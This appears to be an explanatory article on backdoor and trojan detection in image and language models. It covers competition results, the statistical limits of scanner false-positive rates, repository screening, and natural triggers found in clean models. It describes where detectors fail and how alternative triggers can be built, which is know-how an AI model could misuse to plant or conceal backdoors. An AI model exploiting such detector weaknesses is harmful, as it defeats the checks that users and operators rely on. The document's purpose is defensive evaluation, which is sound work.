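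Detectors were much worse at finding the triggers than at naming the target class. In one competition track, entrants had to mark where the patch went in networks known to be backdoored. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area the two covered together. The best entry scored 28.4%, while the top entry in a separate track named the target class correctly 98.6% of the time.

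The challenge also shows how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. After a participant found a loophole in the validation networks, a co-organiser posting as mmazeika (2022) banned the use of incidental differences, such as counters left over from training, in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*. MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the replacement networks. The organisers suspected random variation in the attacks they had sampled. But with 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks in each set, the standard error of such a difference is only about 2.5 points, so something else may have changed too.

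*Tracks*, the challenge's rules page, lists both AUROC and the false positive rate at the threshold at which a detector catches 95% of backdoored networks. The two hypothetical detectors both have an AUROC of 0.95, but this false positive rate is 5% for the first and 0% for the second.

### What 13 clean models can show

Language-model detectors have been tested on a far smaller scale. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls Microsoft's scanner a significant defensive result, partly because it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but not a general certificate of safety.

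Suppose the scanner's true false positive rate is p. If the clean models are independent, the chance of no false alarms among 13 is (1 − p)¹³. The highest rate that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five could therefore have produced this result. Lowering the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 5% would have required 59 clean models with no false alarms, and lowering it to 1% would have required 299.

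The scanner's 88% detection rate for fixed responses (36 of 41 models) is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 96%. Both calculations assume the tested models are a random sample of those the scanner will be used on. But Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the same trigger and response in most of the backdoored models, so the uncertainty about other attacks is larger than calculated.

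*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an even smaller first test of another scanner for language models, with three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" instead of "clean" because it found anomalies but no clear malicious action. Even if a scanner calls none of five clean models backdoored, the upper limit on its false positive rate is 45%. Someone also has to investigate each model labelled "suspicious".

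### Screening a repository

False positives matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 models in a repository are backdoored, and a detector catches 88% of the backdoored models with a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 583 | 9,417 | 10,000 |

Only 88 of the 583 flagged models, or 15%, are backdoored. In a test collection where half of the models are backdoored, as in TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge, 95% of the models flagged by the same detector would be backdoored.

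The test of Microsoft's scanner does not rule out a false positive rate as high as 21%, which would produce about 2,000 false alarms. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be below 0.9%. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing the scanner on 336 clean models without a single false positive.

The operator could run a second detector on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and made mistakes independently, it would flag 77 backdoored models and about 25 clean ones. But detectors tend to share mistakes. Reese and colleagues found that in nine of the first 12 TrojAI rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams, using each team's best entry. A second detector would probably flag many of these models again.

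In several rounds, the commonly misclassified clean models had undergone more adversarial training than other clean models. In some rounds, a disproportionate number were trained on one dataset. In the fifth round, for example, half of the 36 such models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, although there were 11 datasets. The cause remains unclear, because these patterns did not appear in every round and many models with the same settings were not commonly misclassified.

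### Trigger-like patterns in clean models

Some false alarms point to a real weakness in the model. A normally trained model can have a "natural backdoor", a fixed change that makes it misclassify many inputs even though a person would still recognise their original class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65.

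A clean VGG16 ImageNet classifier had a natural trigger of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. Adding this patch made the model assign 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. Text models have similar weaknesses. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a clean sentiment classifier's output on 90% of test reviews.

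Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. If a feature occurs mostly with one class, a network may rely on it too heavily. Reese and colleagues give the example of an aerial-image classifier that associates football pitches with schools. An army could then disguise a base as a school by building a pitch on it.

The TrojAI test teams found weaker natural triggers when they searched for patches on traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round. They optimised patches of several sizes on clean and backdoored models. Large patches often worked on both. Small patches on the sign, the same form as the planted triggers, worked better on some backdoored models, but the search had often rediscovered the planted backdoor. Outside those cases, no small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked.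 Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the programme's scores.

That conclusion may not apply to models in general. The organisers made TrojAI models as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable, so that these would be easier to distinguish from planted triggers. The downloaded VGG16, at 93.8%, is probably closer to the models in a repository. The September 2022 round was also not the best place to look for the cause of shared false alarms, because only one of its 108 clean models was misclassified by at least half of the teams.

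### What a working trigger proves

A candidate trigger that works on many real images shows that the model has an exploitable weakness, but not that someone planted it. In the repository example, there are 99 clean models for every backdoored one, so a working candidate makes an attack more likely than not only if such candidates turn up more than 99 times as often in a backdoored model as in a clean one. The results of Tao and colleagues make such a ratio doubtful for candidates judged only by their success rate.

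Even in a model known to be backdoored, a pattern that works as a trigger may not be the one the attacker chose. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun and Agarwal (2020) created several effective alternative triggers for poisoned classifiers without knowing the original trigger or the training data. They argue that anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can attack it, not just the person who poisoned it.

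*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* reports the same problem with text in the 2023 challenge. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), the organisers had planted 1,000 triggers in a single model. They could therefore check each answer against a list, which a defender does not have.

In a test, a patch's resemblance to the planted trigger can strengthen the evidence that it reflects the backdoor, but only because the testers know what they planted. In the traffic-sign experiment, the test teams examined patches with success rates above 80% on backdoored models. On images from a class the attack had targeted, 73% of these patches led to the attacker's chosen label, and most also looked similar to the planted trigger. One patch on the sign had the same effect as a photo filter but looked nothing like it.

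A defender could also test the candidate trigger on independently trained models for the same task. If it works on those too, the cause is more likely to be shared data than tampering with one model, although an attacker could have poisoned that data. If it works only on the suspect model, tampering becomes more plausible, but a natural backdoor can also be specific to one network.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Tests of detectors count an alarm about a natural backdoor as a false positive, because they label models clean or backdoored according to how they were trained. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one. An operator can therefore reject the model in either case, but would need evidence about its training before accusing the supplier.
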